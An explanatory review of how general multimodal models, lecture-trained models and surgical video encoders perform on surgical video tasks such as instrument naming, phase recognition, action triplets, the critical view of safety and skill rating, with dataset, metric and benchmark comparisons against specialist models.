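# Do general pretrained surgical video models transfer reliably to specialised clinical tasks?

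## What do surgical video models do, and how are they trained?

Surgical video models are computer programs that label video from a camera inside the patient with information such as which instruments are in view, what stage the operation has reached, or whether it is safe to cut. Most of the work is on minimally invasive surgery, where the surgeon operates through small openings while watching a screen, because that video already exists. For years researchers trained a separate model for each task on examples labelled by hand. These labels are scarce because privacy rules restrict the footage, experts have to do or check the labelling, and labelled datasets cover only a small part of the thousands of surgical procedures (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Large-scale Self-supervised Video Foundation Model for Intelligent Surgery*). Many groups therefore now start from a model pretrained on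 much broader material, such as everyday images, narrated teaching videos or unlabelled footage of operations, and try to apply it to the narrow surgical task. How well that works, compared with a specialist model trained on labels for the one task, depends on the task, the kind of pretrained model and what counts as a right answer.

Much of the public data comes from one operation, keyhole removal of the gallbladder (laparoscopic cholecystectomy). Surgeons in the United States perform about 300,000 a year (Wagner, Müller-Stich and colleagues, 2021, *Comparative Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Surgical Workflow and Skill Analysis*). The surgeon lifts the gallbladder, clears the tissue around its duct and artery (the cystic duct and cystic artery), clips and cuts both, peels the gallbladder off the liver and takes it out in a bag. The most common severe complication is bile duct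 injury.

### From naming instruments to rating the surgeon

The easiest task is instrument presence, or listing the instruments in view. A typical frame from the middle of a gallbladder removal shows a grasper holding the organ up and an electric hook cutting the tissue beneath it, so the right answer is "grasper, hook". Definitions of "present" vary. Twinanda, Shehata and colleagues (2016), in *EndoNet*, count a tool only if at least half of its tip is visible. Wagner and colleagues count it from when the tip appears, and still count it when only the shaft remains in view. A model trained on one rule will score lower under the other. Twinanda and colleagues wanted these labels for indexing video archives and for warning when a tool appears in a phase where it does not belong.

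A harder version of the task also requires the model to locate the instrument, either by drawing a box around it or by tracing its outline pixel by pixel. These locations can be used to measure how far an instrument travels. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* (Pescio, Marzola and colleagues, 2026) reviews analyses suggesting that expert surgeons move their instruments over shorter distances, so this measurement could be used in surgical training.

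Phase recognition means naming the stage of the operation. Twinanda and colleagues divide gallbladder removal into seven phases: preparation, Calot triangle dissection (clearing the small area where the cystic duct and usually the artery run), clipping and cutting, gallbladder dissection, gallbladder packaging, cleaning and coagulation, and gallbladder retraction. In their videos, Calot triangle dissection took 954 seconds on average and packaging took 98, roughly 4% of the operation, so a model could miss packaging altogether with little loss of plain accuracy. The phases don't always occur in order, and some operations skip phases. Only 28 of the 33 operations that Wagner and colleagues collected contained all seven.

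The clinical use of phase labels is mostly organisational. Hospital staff who know the phase of an operation can estimate when the operating room will be free. Das, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *PitVis-2023 Challenge*, add that a model could tell nurses and anaesthetists when a new step is about to begin and draft the operation note afterwards. During live surgery, a model can use only the current frame and earlier ones. Wagner's and Das's groups both imposed this rule for phases and steps in their public competitions.

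A phase label such as "clipping and cutting" is coarse, covering the use of several graspers, a clipper that places several clips, and a pair of scissors. An action triplet is more specific because it names an instrument, a verb and a target, as in "clipper, clip, cystic duct" or "scissors, cut, cystic duct". Nwoye, Yu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Rendezvous* that a safety system would need this level of detail, because it has to detect that a clip is being placed on a particular vessel. Triplets are hard to recognise. The liver is in view for most of the operation but counts as a target only when an instrument acts on it. A grasper may be retracting, grasping or dissecting the gallbladder, and Nwoye and colleagues say that even experienced surgeons struggle to tell these apart. Several triplets can also occur in one frame, so the model must match each verb to the correct instrument. *Surgical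 Triplet Recognition via Diffusion Model* (2024) explains that 6 instruments, 10 verbs and 15 targets give 900 possible combinations, of which the dataset keeps 100.

The last two tasks call for expert judgement. The critical view of safety (CVS) is a set of three visual criteria that a surgeon should meet before cutting any duct or artery in gallbladder removal. One criterion is that exactly two structures run into the gallbladder. Achieving the CVS is associated with fewer bile duct injuries, according to *Optimizing Latent Graph Representations of Surgical Scenes for Zero-Shot Domain Transfer* (2024). Surgeons sometimes misjudge whether they have achieved it, and Ríos, Molina-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Cholec80-CVS*, hope that an automatic check would catch some of these errors. The natural time for the check is just before the surgeon places the first clip.

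Skill rating assigns a few scores to a whole video or a long stretch of one. Wagner and colleagues adapted the Global Operative Assessment of Laparoscopic Skills (GOALS), in which a rater gives 1 to 5 points each for depth perception, two-handed dexterity, efficiency, tissue handling and autonomy. They replaced autonomy with the difficulty of the operation, because a camera inside the abdomen does not record how much a senior colleague helped. A trainee might get 4 for tissue handling and 2 for efficiency while dissecting Calot's triangle. Automated rating is meant to provide such feedback more often than senior surgeons have time for.

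### The public datasets and the people who label them

Cholec80, CholecT50, Endoscapes and HeiChole all show gallbladder removal. Murali, Alapatt and colleagues (2023) built Endoscapes for the critical view of safety. Other operations have fewer public videos. *Challenges in multi-centric generalization* (Lavanchy, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) presents videos of gastric bypasses from Strasbourg and Bern, and *AutoLaparo* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) presents videos of hysterectomies (removals of the uterus) from Hong Kong. Das and colleagues assembled videos of operations on tumours of the pituitary gland, which the surgeon reaches through a nostril.

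| Dataset | Operation | Size | Labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholec80 | Gallbladder removal | 80 videos, 13 surgeons | 7 phases, 7 instruments | Twinanda and colleagues |
| CholecT50 | Gallbladder removal | 50 videos, about 161,000 triplet instances | 100 triplets | Nwoye and colleagues |
| Endoscapes | Gallbladder removal | 201 videos | CVS on 11,090 frames; instrument and anatomy locations on 1,933 | Murali and colleagues |
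| HeiChole | Gallbladder removal | 33 videos, 22 hours, three German hospitals | 7 phases, 4 actions, 21 instruments, skill | Wagner and colleagues |
| MultiBypass140 | Gastric bypass | 140 videos, two hospitals | 12 phases, 46 finer steps | Lavanchy and colleagues |
| AutoLaparo | Hysterectomy | 21 videos, 1,388 minutes | 7 phases, camera movements, instrument and uterus outlines | Wang and colleagues |
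| PitVis | Pituitary tumour removal | 25 public videos, 8 private test videos | 12 scored steps, 18 instruments | Das and colleagues |

The labellers range from students to senior surgeons. Two board-certified surgeons, each with more than ten years of practice, marked the phases and steps of MultiBypass140. A gynaecologist with over thirty years of experience and a specialist with three did the same for AutoLaparo. For PitVis, two trainee neurosurgeons labelled the steps, an outside firm without clinical specialists labelled the instruments, and a consultant neurosurgeon checked both sets of labels. Three experts judged the safety criteria in Endoscapes. A senior surgeon defined the phases of Cholec80. In HeiChole, three medical students labelled the phases after special instruction and two rated the surgeons' skill, settling disagreements by discussion, so a model that matches the reference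 skill ratings is matching students' judgements.

Labellers also disagree. *Analyzing the impact of surgical technique on intraoperative adverse events* reports agreement between observers on the phase and step definitions of MultiBypass140, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.96 for phases and 0.81 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. We can hardly expect a model to match the step labels more closely than a second surgeon does.

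The same operation can also look quite different between hospitals. Lavanchy and colleagues found that Strasbourg surgeons routinely perform parts of the bypass that Bern surgeons often omit, so the average Bern video has two fewer phases and six fewer steps and is 38 minutes shorter.

Two properties of the data affect nearly every comparison. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so a fair test must keep all frames from one patient in either the training data or the test data. *Scaling up self-supervised learning for improved surgical foundation models* (2025), the SurgeNetXL paper, splits Endoscapes this way. The public gallbladder datasets also share material. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* lists Cholec80, CholecT50 and Endoscapes among those that overlap, so a model pretrained on one of them may have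 been trained on test videos from another.

### Four kinds of model

EndoNet, which Twinanda and colleagues introduced together with Cholec80, is an example of a specialist model. They started with AlexNet, a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and continued its training on 40 of the 80 gallbladder videos. The new network had one output for each of the seven tools, and it fed these into a layer with one output for each of the seven phases. A separate statistical model of which phase tends to follow which then smoothed the sequence of predicted phases. EndoNet can only output those tools and phases.

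So specialist models usually begin with general pretraining too. Most teams in Das and colleagues' competition also started from networks trained on ImageNet, the collection of everyday photographs used to train AlexNet. A specialist is defined by its later training on labelled surgical data and its fixed list of answers. The important comparison is therefore between different amounts and kinds of pretraining, with or without labels for the task.

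General multimodal models such as GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen-VL take images or video together with text, and were not built for surgery. At the core of each is a language model trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word fragment. *Systematic Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Artificial Intelligence* (Rau, Endo and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers then train a separate visual component to convert images into a form the language model can process. These models answer in ordinary text, so users can ask them any question, including ones they were not specifically trained to answer.

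Lecture-trained models such as SurgVLP, HecVL and PeskaVLP learn from narrated teaching videos to match each clip with the words spoken over it and distinguish that pairing from wrong ones. The trained model can then score how well a picture fits a sentence. To identify the surgical phase in a picture, users write a sentence for each of the seven phases and choose the one with the highest score.

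A surgical video encoder turns a frame or clip into a list of numbers, called features. It learns to do this from footage of operations, without labels or text. Yang and colleagues trained SurgVISTA on 3,650 videos containing about 3.55 million frames from more than twenty kinds of operation. The model learned to rebuild hidden parts of each video and, at the same time, to reproduce the image features of an existing expert model for surgery. SurgeNetXL, ZEN and SurgRec are encoders of the same kind. An encoder cannot name surgical instruments on its own. Someone has to supply labels and train at least a small output layer before it can do any clinical task.

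### Ways of using a pretrained model

Zero-shot use means applying a model without any labelled examples of the target task. For phase recognition, Rau and colleagues gave general multimodal models a frame and a list of possible phases and asked them to pick one. A zero-shot model's pretraining data may well still have included surgical images, or even related labelled data. Some researchers also use "zero-shot" when they move a specialist model to a new hospital without further training. That is better called an out-of-domain test, because the specialist has already been trained on many labels for the same task from elsewhere.

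A user can also put a few labelled examples in the prompt, such as a frame from each surgical phase with the phase's name, before the frame to be classified. This is called few-shot prompting, or in-context learning. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) do not change, so the examples affect the output only while they are in the prompt.

The remaining methods change or add weights, so they need more labels. One method freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small new output layer. If the model turns each frame into 1,024 features and the task is to classify frames into seven surgical phases, that layer has 1,024 × 7 weights plus 7 offsets, or 7,175 trainable parameters. The layer can only recombine the existing features, so it cannot learn to tell a clipped duct from an unclipped one if those features don't capture the difference.

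Full fine-tuning continues training every weight on the labelled examples, so the features themselves can change to suit the task. This takes more computing and makes a large network more likely to memorise a small dataset. *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures* (2026) reports tests of the ZEN encoder both frozen and fully fine-tuned. It helps to know which setup produced a published score, because a frozen test better shows what pretraining supplied, while a fine-tuned test is closer to what a hospital would want to install.

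LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, lies between these two. Most of a large model's weights sit in big rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W as it is and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains 1,048,576 weights. With a rank of 8, B has 1,024 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,024 columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, but B and A together contain only 16,384 numbers. Training adjusts only these numbers, about 1.6% of the original count. The correction can therefore change W in at most eight independent directions. That is often enough to teach a model a new set of labels or a new answer format, but one has to test whether it is enough for a new visual skill.

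### How the answers are scored

The field uses half a dozen measures, and they can rank the same models differently.

- Accuracy is the share of frames, or of individual yes-or-no decisions, that the model gets right.
- Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes, where F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), with TP the correct detections, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. A rare instrument weighs as much as a common one.
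- Mean average precision (mAP) ranks all frames by the model's confidence that a class is present, averages the precision (the share of detections that are correct) over the successive points in the ranking where a true case turns up, and then averages over classes.
- Exact match gives 1 if the predicted set of labels is identical to the reference set and 0 otherwise.
- Jaccard similarity is the number of items in both the prediction and the reference, divided by the number in either. For phases, the items are the frames assigned to a phase.
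- Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the model reports only the grasper in the frame with the grasper and the hook, its score depends on the metric. Exact match is 0 because the predicted and actual sets differ. Jaccard similarity is 0.5 because one instrument is in both sets and two are in at least one. F1 for this frame is 2/3, with one correct detection, one miss and no false alarms. If the list has seven instruments and each counts as a separate yes-or-no decision, accuracy is 86% because the model got six right.

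Kappa matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. In the Endoscapes test set, only 17.1% of frames meet the second of the three safety criteria, according to *Optimizing Latent Graph Representations*. A program that always answered "not met", known as the majority baseline, would be right on 82.9% of frames. Its chance agreement is also 82.9%, so its kappa is 0. For graded scores such as skill, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How to "train" a surgeon?*, use a weighted kappa, which penalises larger errors more. With quadratic weights, a two-point error is penalised four times as heavily as a one-point error.

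The choice of measure also depends on the kind of model. Average precision needs a confidence value for every class in every frame. A specialist model or a fine-tuned encoder routinely produces these values, while a general multimodal model normally replies with a list of words. The ZEN developers therefore score action triplets on CholecT50 by mean average precision, while Zhang and colleagues, who test general models, score triplets from the same dataset by macro F1. Both scores are percentages, but the difference between them does not measure the gap between the two kinds of model.

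## How well do general models read surgical video without further training?

General multimodal models with no surgical training can answer simple questions about what is in a surgical image, and the better ones can name common instruments. They do much worse on questions that require knowing how the operation goes. Scores have also changed quickly. On one public gallbladder dataset, the best general model of early 2026 scored ten times as high as an open model from a year earlier, so a score means little without the model's name and date.

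### Questions that need no surgical knowledge

Mayer, Rädsch and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Surgical Data*, tested seeing and surgical knowledge separately. They used a set of rules to generate 167,384 questions from existing outlines of the instruments in videos of 30 bowel and rectal operations. The questions covered features such as the instruments' number, size, colour and relative position. Six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered such questions about as well for surgical images as for everyday ones. People did much better on both.

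Surgical images look quite unlike everyday ones, with poor contrast and overlapping organs that lack sharp edges. Mayer and colleagues also found that the visual component of Qwen2-VL represents surgical and everyday images differently. It is a little surprising that these differences didn't seem to matter much for simple questions.

The group then tested the models on questions that need surgical knowledge. Some of these were about gallbladder videos and came in three levels of difficulty, with harder questions requiring the model to combine more facts about the objects in view. Scores fell as difficulty rose, and every model did only slightly better than random guessing on the hardest level and on the critical view of safety. QvQ 72B, a version of Qwen2-VL that writes out its reasoning before answering, did worse than the ordinary model of the same size.

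### Naming the instruments

Rau and colleagues published the first broad comparison in April 2025. They tested 11 models on 17 visual tasks using 13 datasets, in 38 combinations of task and dataset. The videos covered keyhole, robotic and open surgery. Eight of the models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, answer in text. The other three (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SurgVLP, which was trained on lectures) score how well an image matches a sentence.

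GPT-4o was the best of the general models at naming instruments. On the HeiChole gallbladder videos it reached an F1 of 0.34, while a specialist model trained on labelled videos from the same collection reached 0.62. The comparison favours the specialist, which usually loses accuracy on videos from other collections. Even so, an F1 of 0.34 means that GPT-4o missed many instruments or reported ones that weren't there. Its lead over the other general models varied from 48% on Cholec80 to 3% on HeiChole.

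Zhang and colleagues published a larger test, SurgKnowBench, in November 2026. They tested 17 models on 376,602 samples from 11 public datasets covering seven kinds of operation. On instrument naming, 16 of the 17 beat the majority baseline of 13.5% macro F1, but the best, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached only 26.1%. Models did worse when they also had to draw a box around each instrument. The best, InternVL2.5-78B, scored 22.7%, and several scored zero.

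SurgKnowBench is recent, but it tests fairly old or small models. Its only two proprietary models, GPT-4o-mini (2024) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025), are the small, cheap versions in their families. Their scores on instruments, 22.8% and 18.2%, do not establish the limit for proprietary models in late 2026.

*A Comparative Study in Surgical AI* (Skobelev, Fithian and colleagues, 2026) looked only at instruments but tested newer models. Its main dataset, SDSC-EEA, comes from the Surgical Data Science Collective (SDSC), a non-profit that collects surgical video. It holds 67,634 labelled frames from 66 operations in which surgeons reached the base of the skull through the nose. Ten surgeons at seven institutions in the United States, France and Spain donated the recordings.

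The labels cover 31 instruments. A frame contains 1.7 of them on average, and a suction tube appears in 63% of frames. Three annotators without clinical experience labelled the frames after reading descriptions of the tools and looking at example pictures. Reviewers corrected fewer than 10% of the frames, so a lay person can learn this task quickly.

The researchers gave 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download, each frame along with the list of 31 names, and scored the answers by exact match. The majority baseline, which always gives the most common name, scored 13.4%. Only Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest model, beat this, with 14.5%. Gemma 3 27B, a 2025 model from Google, got 9.8%.

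These figures come from the 13 operations that the researchers held back to test the models they trained. Zero-shot models have not learned from the labels of any of the 66 operations, so they can be fairly tested on all of them. On the full dataset, two models beat the 12.1% baseline, Qwen3-VL-235B with 16.3% and Qwen3-VL-32B with 14.6%. The general models do slightly better than on the 13 operations, but still fall very far short of the annotators.

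Exact match gives no credit for partly correct answers, so it is especially strict on models that name too many tools. For one frame that showed a drill and a suction tube, Gemma 3 27B listed a curette, a grasper, irrigation, monopolar electrocautery and suction, of which only suction was right. But even on Jaccard similarity, which gives partial credit, Gemma scored 26.0%, below the majority baseline's 31.9%.

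In a small experiment, Skobelev and colleagues also found that language models seemed to answer almost all written questions about pituitary tumour surgery correctly. The same sort of model may still fail to recognise the tools in a picture of the operation.

### Large differences between proprietary models

The SDSC videos are private, so the researchers could not send them to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. They tested those companies' models on CholecT50, the public gallbladder surgery dataset, which has only six instruments. A model that always answered "grasper, hook" would be right on 34.8% of its test frames.

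| Model, tested without further training | Exact match on CholecT50 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 69.15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.37% |
| Majority baseline | 34.76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.73% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.87% |

Two general models from the same few months can differ by a factor of two on the same frames. Gemini 3 Flash scored far above the baseline and GPT-5.4 scored below it, so a hospital that tested only one of them could misjudge how well general models do the task. Models that Skobelev and colleagues trained on CholecT50 did better than both, scoring 81% to 83%.

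Gemini's 69% warrants caution because CholecT50 is public, and Skobelev and colleagues point out that its images may have been part of the models' training data. The figure also covers only six instruments, far fewer than 31.

An expanded version of *A Comparative Study in Surgical AI* adds two more public datasets, with weaker results. On PitVis, which covers 18 instruments used in pituitary surgery, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the five proprietary models, with 57.65%. On SurgVU, which shows robotic training sessions on pig tissue with 17 instruments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best with 23.05%, against a majority baseline of 16.94%, although it had done worst of the five on CholecT50. Gemini 3.1 Pro was close behind with 22.46%, and the other three were at or below the baseline. A hospital can therefore infer rather little about other operations from a good result on gallbladder videos.

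*Why AI Can't Yet Perform in the Operating Room*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where several of the researchers work, argues that massive amounts of general data weaken a model's ability to recognise surgical tools. The study doesn't support this. Among the 19 open models, those with higher scores on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, tended to do better on the neurosurgical frames, and larger models tended to beat smaller ones, but the gains were too small to be useful.

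### Medical training has mostly not helped

MedGemma, a version of Gemma that Google adapted for medicine, did worse than ordinary Gemma. On the 13 held-back neurosurgical operations, MedGemma 3 27B scored 6.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 9.8%. The gap was smaller over all 66 operations, at 5.7% against 6.9%.

Mayer and colleagues found something similar when they compared the medical and general versions of Mini-InternVL, a small open model, at three sizes. The medical versions did worse throughout. The researchers attribute this to how little surgery the medical training data contained, which seems plausible, since training on X-rays and skin photographs would not teach a model about clip appliers. The three medical models in SurgKnowBench did not consistently beat the general ones either.

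The one partial exception is Med-Gemini, a medical version of Gemini. When Rau and colleagues tested it, it came first in recognising anatomy and in recognising actions in videos of open surgery, and on the second task it beat every other model by at least 18%. However, licences limited which datasets they could use with Med-Gemini, so it's hard to say how general this advantage was.

### Phases, actions and triplets

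Phase recognition depends much more on knowledge of the operation, and the results are uneven. In Rau and colleagues' test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did well on some phases of gallbladder removal, with F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.73 for Calot triangle dissection and packaging. Packaging is visually obvious because the surgeon puts the gallbladder into a plastic bag, so a model can recognise it from the ordinary meaning of the word, without surgical training.

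Results on gastric bypass were very different. Both models had F1 scores under 0.03 on several phases. Some of these were specialised, such as testing the new join between stomach and bowel for leaks, or closing the gaps left in the tissue that holds the bowel, but others were ordinary, such as "preparation". SurgVLP, which was trained on narrated videos that included gastric bypasses, scored above zero on every phase.

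SurgVLP's ranking depended on how much surgical knowledge the task needed. It came first on risk and safety tasks, which include the critical view of safety. It came second to GPT-4o on phases, by an average of 11%, and on actions, by an average of 17%. It came fourth on recognising tools, hands and anatomy. SurgVLP had far less training data than GPT-4o, so these results suggest that a modest amount of surgical video can make up for much less general training on some tasks.

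The other two sentence-matching models, CLIP and OpenCLIP, learned from general images and captions. They seemed surprisingly good at recognising actions when each action was a separate yes-or-no question. However, Rau and colleagues had set the cut-off between yes and no using the test dataset itself, so the predictions used some information about the labels. When the models had to choose one action from a list instead, their F1 fell to 0.08.

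SurgKnowBench tested phase recognition across seven kinds of operation, and no model beat the majority baseline of 29.9%. The most accurate, the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision, reached 24.8%. However, the baseline depends on knowing which phase is most common, information that a zero-shot model doesn't have. Most of the models scored about twice the 10.2% achieved by random guessing, so they were getting some information from the frame. They also saw only single frames, whereas a specialist can normally use what happened earlier in the operation.

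The models scored lowest on triplets, where they had to get the instrument, verb and target all correct. The best of the 17 models, InternVL2.5-78B, had a macro F1 of 4.9%, and three did no better than the 1.6% expected from random guessing. The triplet samples came from at most five videos, too few for Zhang and colleagues to run significance tests. The ranking of the models therefore means little, but their scores were clearly low overall.

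Naming the action alone was easier. GPT-4o-mini led on this with 27.1%, against a majority baseline of 17.6%.

### Skill, gestures and errors

Tasks that need video rather than a single picture were hard for every model that Rau and colleagues tested. In one task, models had to identify the gesture in a short clip from a list of 15, such as pulling a suture with both hands. No model reached an F1 of 0.1. GPT-4o did better at recognising errors, with an F1 of up to 0.52 when choosing between four types, including bile spillage and thermal injury (a burn to nearby tissue). But it could not reliably find when in a clip the error happened. Qwen2-VL scored higher on this, though it often gave the same answer whatever the clip showed.

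SurgKnowBench had the same problem with skill ratings. Most surgeons in the data got a middling score on the five-point scale, so always guessing the most common score is off by only 0.63 points on average. None of the 17 models had a smaller error. Weighted kappa is a more informative measure, and the highest was 0.14, from Qwen3-VL-32B.

General models do have an advantage in explaining surgery. *SurgAtlas* (2026) introduces a dataset of 2,391 hours of narrated surgical video and compares general models with its own surgical model, which has about 8 billion parameters. The surgical model was ahead in every broad category of question except the one that asked why the surgeon was doing something, where OpenAI's GPT-5 models led by about 10 points. This fits with the general models' good results on the written questions about pituitary surgery, since they know a good deal about surgery from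 text.

### What improved between model generations

Progress is hard to measure by comparing studies because each uses different frames, labels and scoring. The clearest evidence comes from Qwen, because Zhang's and Skobelev's groups both tested two generations with 32 billion parameters, released in March and September 2025.

| Task and measure | Majority baseline | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Source |
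|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments, macro F1 | 13.5 | 18.0 | 26.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Instruments with boxes, F1 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 14.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Neurosurgical instruments, exact match | 13.4 | 5.4 | 11.0 | Skobelev and colleagues |
| Actions, macro F1 | 17.6 | 14.3 | 21.3 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Skill, weighted kappa × 100 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 14.3 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Phases, accuracy | 29.9 | 22.0 | 23.7 | Zhang and colleagues |
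| Triplets, macro F1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | Zhang and colleagues |

Qwen's ability to name and locate instruments improved a lot in six months. Its action recognition and skill ratings also improved, but its phase recognition hardly changed. Its triplet score doubled but remained close to zero.

The improvement wasn't steady, though. On the neurosurgical frames, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 4.6%, slightly below the 5.7% of its predecessor from September 2024. Longer reasoning also had mixed effects. In SurgKnowBench, the "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B did better than the ordinary version on phases (23.2% against 18.9%) but much worse on actions (3.9% against 13.5%).

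*SurgAtlas* reports results for newer proprietary models on four phase and action benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had macro F1 scores between 21% and 47%, and GPT-5.1 scored lower on all four, between 13% and 36%. These scores can't be compared directly with those of Rau and colleagues, who reported many of their phase results one phase at a time. Still, even the top score of 47% would mean frequent mistakes in an operating room. Newer models therefore seem to recognise phases much better than random guessing would, but not nearly well enough to be useful without further training.

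SDSC and Chicago Booth now run a public leaderboard for surgical video understanding that compares general models with small specialist models. The specialist on its instrument page is YOLOv12-m, an object detector with 26 million parameters. It scored 82.78% exact match on PitVis and 51.75% on SurgVU, according to skblv's model cards *yolov12m-pitvis-instruments* and *yolov12m-surgvu-instruments*. The best of the five proprietary models scored 57.65% and 23.05%, so the specialist led by more than 25 points on both datasets in early 2026.

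Another page of the leaderboard covers recommendations. A model sees one frame of a gallbladder removal and chooses the surgeon's next action from five options, such as clipping a vessel or coagulating tissue. Even a small model trained on this task gets only 45.6% on 353 test frames, as skblv reports in *yolo11m-cls-sapbench-action*. According to the model card, one frame is often not enough to tell what the surgeon will do next. A low score from a general model would therefore be weak evidence that it can't follow an operation.

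The newest models in these studies are from the generation of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and Claude Fable, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 have come out since. Instrument naming improved so much between earlier generations that the instrument scores above are probably too low for the best current models, at least on common operations such as gallbladder removal. This is less clear for phases, where progress has been slower. The triplet scores below 5% come from open models and two small proprietary ones, so it's unclear how well the largest models would do.

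## What do models learn from narrated surgical lectures?

Surgeons publish many teaching videos in which they narrate a recorded operation. The narration roughly describes what is on screen, so models can learn from it instead of from labels made by experts. Models trained on these lectures can name surgical phases and instruments without labelled examples, and they generally do this better than models trained only on everyday images. However, the early ones scored far below specialist models, and newer ones have closed only part of the gap.

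### Turning speech into training data

*Learning multi-modal representations by watching hundreds of surgical video lectures* (Yuan, Srivastav and colleagues, 2023) describes SurgVLP, the first of these models, which was trained on 1,326 lectures totalling about 300 hours. Most came from WebSurg, a free teaching site, and the rest from YouTube and the European Association of Endoscopic Surgery. The lectures mainly show keyhole operations on the digestive organs, hernia repairs and operations for obesity.

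The researchers transcribed the speech with two programs because each made different mistakes. Whisper, a general speech recogniser, writes complete sentences but gets surgical words wrong. It transcribed "trocar", the tube through which instruments enter the abdomen, as "choker". Amazon's medical transcriber gets such words right but tends to break sentences into fragments.

To cut a clip, the researchers picked a sentence from the Amazon transcript that contained a surgical term and found the sentences in the Whisper transcript that overlapped it in time. They then chose a random moment within those sentences and cut up to ten seconds of video around it. This gave 25,578 clips with matching text.

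Two networks process each pair. An image network, ResNet-50, turns each of four frames from the clip into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and averages the four embeddings. A text network already trained on clinical notes turns the sentence into an embedding of the same length. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

Training adjusts both networks so that each clip's embedding moves towards that of its own sentence and away from those of other sentences. For a batch of B clips, the contrastive loss is

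L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between clip i and sentence j. The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the correct sentence. The temperature τ, which is 0.3 in SurgVLP, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect that share.

Here is an example with three clips and made-up similarities:

| Clip shows | "dissect with the hook" | "clip the cystic duct" | "put it in the bag" | Share for the right sentence | Loss |
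|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook dissecting | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 67% | 0.41 |
| Clipper on the duct | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 24% | 1.41 |
| Gallbladder in a bag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 79% | 0.24 |

The average loss is 0.68, mostly from the second clip, which the model matches with the wrong sentence. If training raised that clip's similarity with "clip the cystic duct" to 0.6 and lowered its similarity with "dissect with the hook" to 0.3, the average would fall to 0.35.

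SurgVLP applies this loss to the Amazon sentences. Each clip also has two Whisper sentences, and a second version of the loss adds their terms together, so matching either one lowers the loss. This helps when a lecturer describes a step a little before or after it appears in the video.

For each clip, the loss treats every sentence in the batch except the clip's own as wrong, even if another one also fits. A batch of 80 clips may contain two that show a hook dissecting the gallbladder, and training then pushes each clip away from the other's sentence, which describes it quite well.

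### Naming phases and instruments without labels

SurgVLP classifies a frame's surgical phase by picking the sentence whose embedding is most similar to the frame's. For the packaging phase in the Cholec80 gallbladder videos, the researchers wrote "In packaging phase I put the gallbladder into the specimen bag". Full sentences worked better than phase names such as "gallbladder packaging", probably because lecturers also speak in sentences.

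Several instruments can be in view at once, so the model scores each one separately. It compares the video with a sentence for each instrument, such as "I use clipper to clip it", and the similarity serves as its confidence that the instrument is present.

Yuan and colleagues compared SurgVLP with CLIP, which learned from 400 million everyday images and captions, and with specialist models trained on labels:

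| Task and measure | CLIP | SurgVLP | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments, mAP | 22.6 | 33.3 | 85.3 |
| Phases, macro F1 | 10.4 | 24.0 | 67.3 |
| Triplets, mAP | 3.1 | 7.0 | 30.8 |

SurgVLP beat CLIP on all three tasks but scored only 39% as high as the specialist on instruments, 36% on phases and 23% on triplets. The paper describes its instrument recognition as close to that of a supervised ResNet-50 and singles out the specimen bag, but SurgVLP scored 64.9 on the bag and the ResNet-50 scored 93.8. The gap was wider on the clipper (16.2 against 94.9) and scissors (7.8 against 81.2). SurgVLP averaged 33.3 on instruments, which is much closer to the 19.3 of a network with random weights than to the specialist's score.

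Lecture training didn't help everywhere. On gallbladder dissection, one of the two longest phases, SurgVLP scored an F1 of 11.9, compared with 20.1 for CLIP. CLIP was also slightly better at recognising the grasper.

### Longer texts and the order of steps

A clip of a few seconds often doesn't show what the surgeon is trying to achieve. The lecture websites also provide a title, a summary and a list of key steps for many videos, and *HecVL* (Yuan, Srivastav and colleagues, 2024) uses these as extra training text. It learns from the 25,578 short clips with their speech, 10,304 longer segments with the names of key steps, and 1,076 whole videos with their summaries. For the longer segments, it averages the embeddings of the clips inside them and applies the same kind of contrastive loss. Each of the three levels has its own embedding space, so that training doesn't pull a clip towards both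 a remark about the hook and a summary of the whole operation in the same space.

Adding the key steps helped most on gastric bypass, raising F1 from 6.9 to 15.5 on videos from Strasbourg and from 7.2 to 12.9 on videos from Bern. On gallbladder removal, the gain was under one point.

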